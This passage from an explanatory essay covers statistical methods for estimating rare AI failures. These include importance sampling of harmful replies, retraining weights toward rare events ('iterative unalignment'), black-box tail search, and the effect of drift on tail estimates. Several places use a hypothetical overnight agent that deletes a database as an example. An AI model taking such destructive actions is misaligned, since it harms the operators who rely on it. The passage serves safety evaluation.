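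Angell and colleagues tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 replies per request, drawn by ordinary sampling. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many replies contain one harmful reply on average, so the check is weakest for the rarest failures.

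They also found that rewording a request can greatly change its risk. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they put the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in 1,000. An accurate estimate for one query can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when thousands of users ask the same thing in their own words. To allow for this, they estimated the risk for 30% of their reworded queries and used the results to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but both groups came from one random split.

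Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated event probabilities as low as one in a billion in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A developer would need about 100 billion replies to measure such a rate to within 10% by ordinary sampling. They instead retrain the model's weights step by step to make the event more likely, with a penalty that keeps the altered model close to the original. This was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, even counting the retraining. In one set of tests, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

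They used small models and simple events, mostly the appearance of a particular word, because they needed to know the true probabilities. The probability of a real failure is harder to estimate because the failure can happen in many ways. Suppose the overnight agent has a 2 in 100 million chance of deleting a database by misreading a folder name, and an 8 in 100 million chance of deleting it while clearing disk space. If the altered model almost always takes the first route, most estimates will be near 2 in 100 million, a fifth of the true total. Repeating the estimate will usually give the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their check on the weights can look good even when a whole route is missing.

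Both methods require access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents an agent doesn't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction with the most severe replies, and varies these prompts at random, rejecting any change that makes the reply less severe than the current cut-off. Then it raises the cut-off and repeats. If each of two rounds keeps the worst tenth, and 30 of the 100 prompts in the last set reach the target severity, the estimated probability of a reply that severe is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

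Eshra and colleagues used this method to study excessively long and repetitive replies, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. Their prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so the probabilities apply to those prompts, and they caution against reading them as rates in real use. The probabilities are better suited to comparing models than to setting an operator's margin.

### Why drift does more damage in the tail

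All these methods assume that future rare cases will come from the same process as the cases the researchers studied. Drift in that process, like doubt about the log, matters far more when estimating a very small failure probability than when setting a 90% margin.

If a model update makes the agent fail badly on one job in 1,000, a 90% margin will barely change, but an earlier estimate of 1 in 100,000 for severe failures will be about a hundred times too low. At 20 jobs a night, the first such failure would take 50 nights on average to appear, and the log would look normal until then.

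A general increase in the spread of errors has a similar effect. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and their standard deviation grows by 20%, the exceedance rates of three margins change as follows:

| Exceedance rate before | Exceedance rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 1.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.50% | 5 times |
| 1 in a million | 37 in a million | 37 times |

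The operator can check the first margin within a few hundred jobs. For the third margin, 10,000 jobs after the change would most likely contain no exceedance, so the operator would have no direct sign that the margin had failed.

If ordinary errors become more spread out, an operator can adjust the whole distribution, but this works only if the tail changes in the same way as the rest. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts as new queries come in during deployment, which should help with gradual changes. After a sudden change to a new model, the ten highest scores in the log may all come from the old model, and the operator has to collect many new cases before the fit describes the new model.

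### Failures without a score

To extrapolate, the operator needs a number that rises as failure gets closer. Overruns are already measured in minutes, and Jones and colleagues created such a number for harmful answers by estimating their probability. To use importance sampling, the operator needs at least a test that detects the failure, and usually also a signal to guide the sampling towards it. Yang and colleagues use a separate signal that shows whether the altered model is getting closer to the event, because the event itself is too rare to learn from.

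Many serious failures have no such number. Littlewood and Strigini note that software typically fails because of a specific, non-obvious combination of events rather than because some identifiable stress is too high. If the overnight agent deleted a database because a folder had an unusual name, neither its earlier running times nor a curve fitted to the ten longest overruns would have revealed the risk.

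Once an incident has happened, or someone has imagined it, the operator can devise a score for it. For example, the operator could have the agent work on copies of the database and count the records each job tries to delete, using stored transcripts to count them for past jobs. This helps only when failures build up through larger and larger deletions, so it gives no warning about an agent that normally deletes no records and then deletes all of them with one command.

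To find kinds of failure that nobody has named, the operator can use an audit like OpenAI's, which looks for anything unusual. But it needs ten occurrences to recognise a new type. If even one occurrence would be unacceptable, the operator has to rely on hard limits instead.
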